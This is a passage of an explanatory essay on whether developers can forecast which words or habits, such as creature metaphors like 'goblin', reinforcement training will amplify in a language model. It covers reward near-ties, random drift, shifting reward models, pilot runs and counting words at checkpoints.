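It may be feasible to predict which family of words training will amplify, even if predicting the exact word is not. If "goblin" and "gnome" earn almost the same reward, finding out which earns more takes a lot of data. Suppose that swapping one for the other changes an answer's score by 0.01 standard deviations on average, and that these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the same units. Comparing this one pair would then take about 9,600 edited answers for an even chance of detecting the difference.

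Even a perfect measurement might not help much. In the earlier simple two-creature model of drift, an advantage of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 13,000 rounds to match the effect of chance. In a shorter run, chance would mostly decide which creature led. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues similarly found that two runs with the same settings could end with opposite results when the expected number of successful groups was near the threshold.

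The forecaster may also be measuring the wrong features, as researchers did when they concluded that maze agents preferred colour to shape. A language model could rely on an internal feature that makes it mention goblins, raccoons and pigeons but that no list of concepts includes.

The reward can change during training. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks and used them to recalibrate its judges. Early on, raters' overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything relevant. As the model improved, their preferences depended more on whether the answer stayed focused. A forecast based on the original reward would gradually go out of date.

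A forecaster could still assign probabilities, such as a 40% chance that goblins lead, 25% for gremlins and 35% for all other creatures, and these could be well calibrated over many runs. The argument from chance and near-ties applies only to words with similar rewards and starting rates, so a word with a clear advantage in both should usually win.

The main reply to the argument is that developers don't need to calculate which word training will amplify, because they can do a cheap pilot run. They can count every word before and after the pilot, so they don't need to guess which words to check, and features nobody has identified will still have their usual effect. If the same word increased most in all five pilots, and the developer had no prior expectation about how consistent the results would be, the chance of it increasing most in a sixth run would be about 86%. If a different creature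 led each time, the developer would have learned that they can predict the family of words but not the particular word.

Pilot runs that use little compute can mislead because they are short. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided the budget of a full run into eight short runs, each starting from the original model. At least one of the eight learned to switch tools in only 3 of 10 trials, which implies a success rate of about 4% for each short run. By comparison, 9 of 10 full runs succeeded. Several pilots could therefore show no sign of a habit that the main run would almost certainly develop.

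The developer can make the pilot more informative about a particular habit by making that habit common at the start. Under the growth equation, the log-odds of a word that appears in 20% of answers change about 16 times as fast as those of a word that appears in 1%. Reflection did something similar to teach its model to admit when it didn't know an answer. The model rarely did this, so Reflection first fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which were such admissions, and then rewarded it for making them at the right times. A developer could likewise fine-tune a model to use creature metaphors often, then see whether the reward made them more or less common. This test, too, requires the developer to know which habit to look for.

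A developer can also use the main run as its own pilot by counting words at each checkpoint. Suppose that, in a run without a KL penalty, a word goes from 0.1% of answers to 0.275%, a rise of 175%. According to the growth equation, it would reach half of all answers after only 59% as much training as that rise took. If a KL penalty had already brought training close to its optimum, the word might rise no further. A developer who sees such a rise therefore needs to know whether the word is still gaining from one checkpoint to the next, even if it is still too rare for users to notice.
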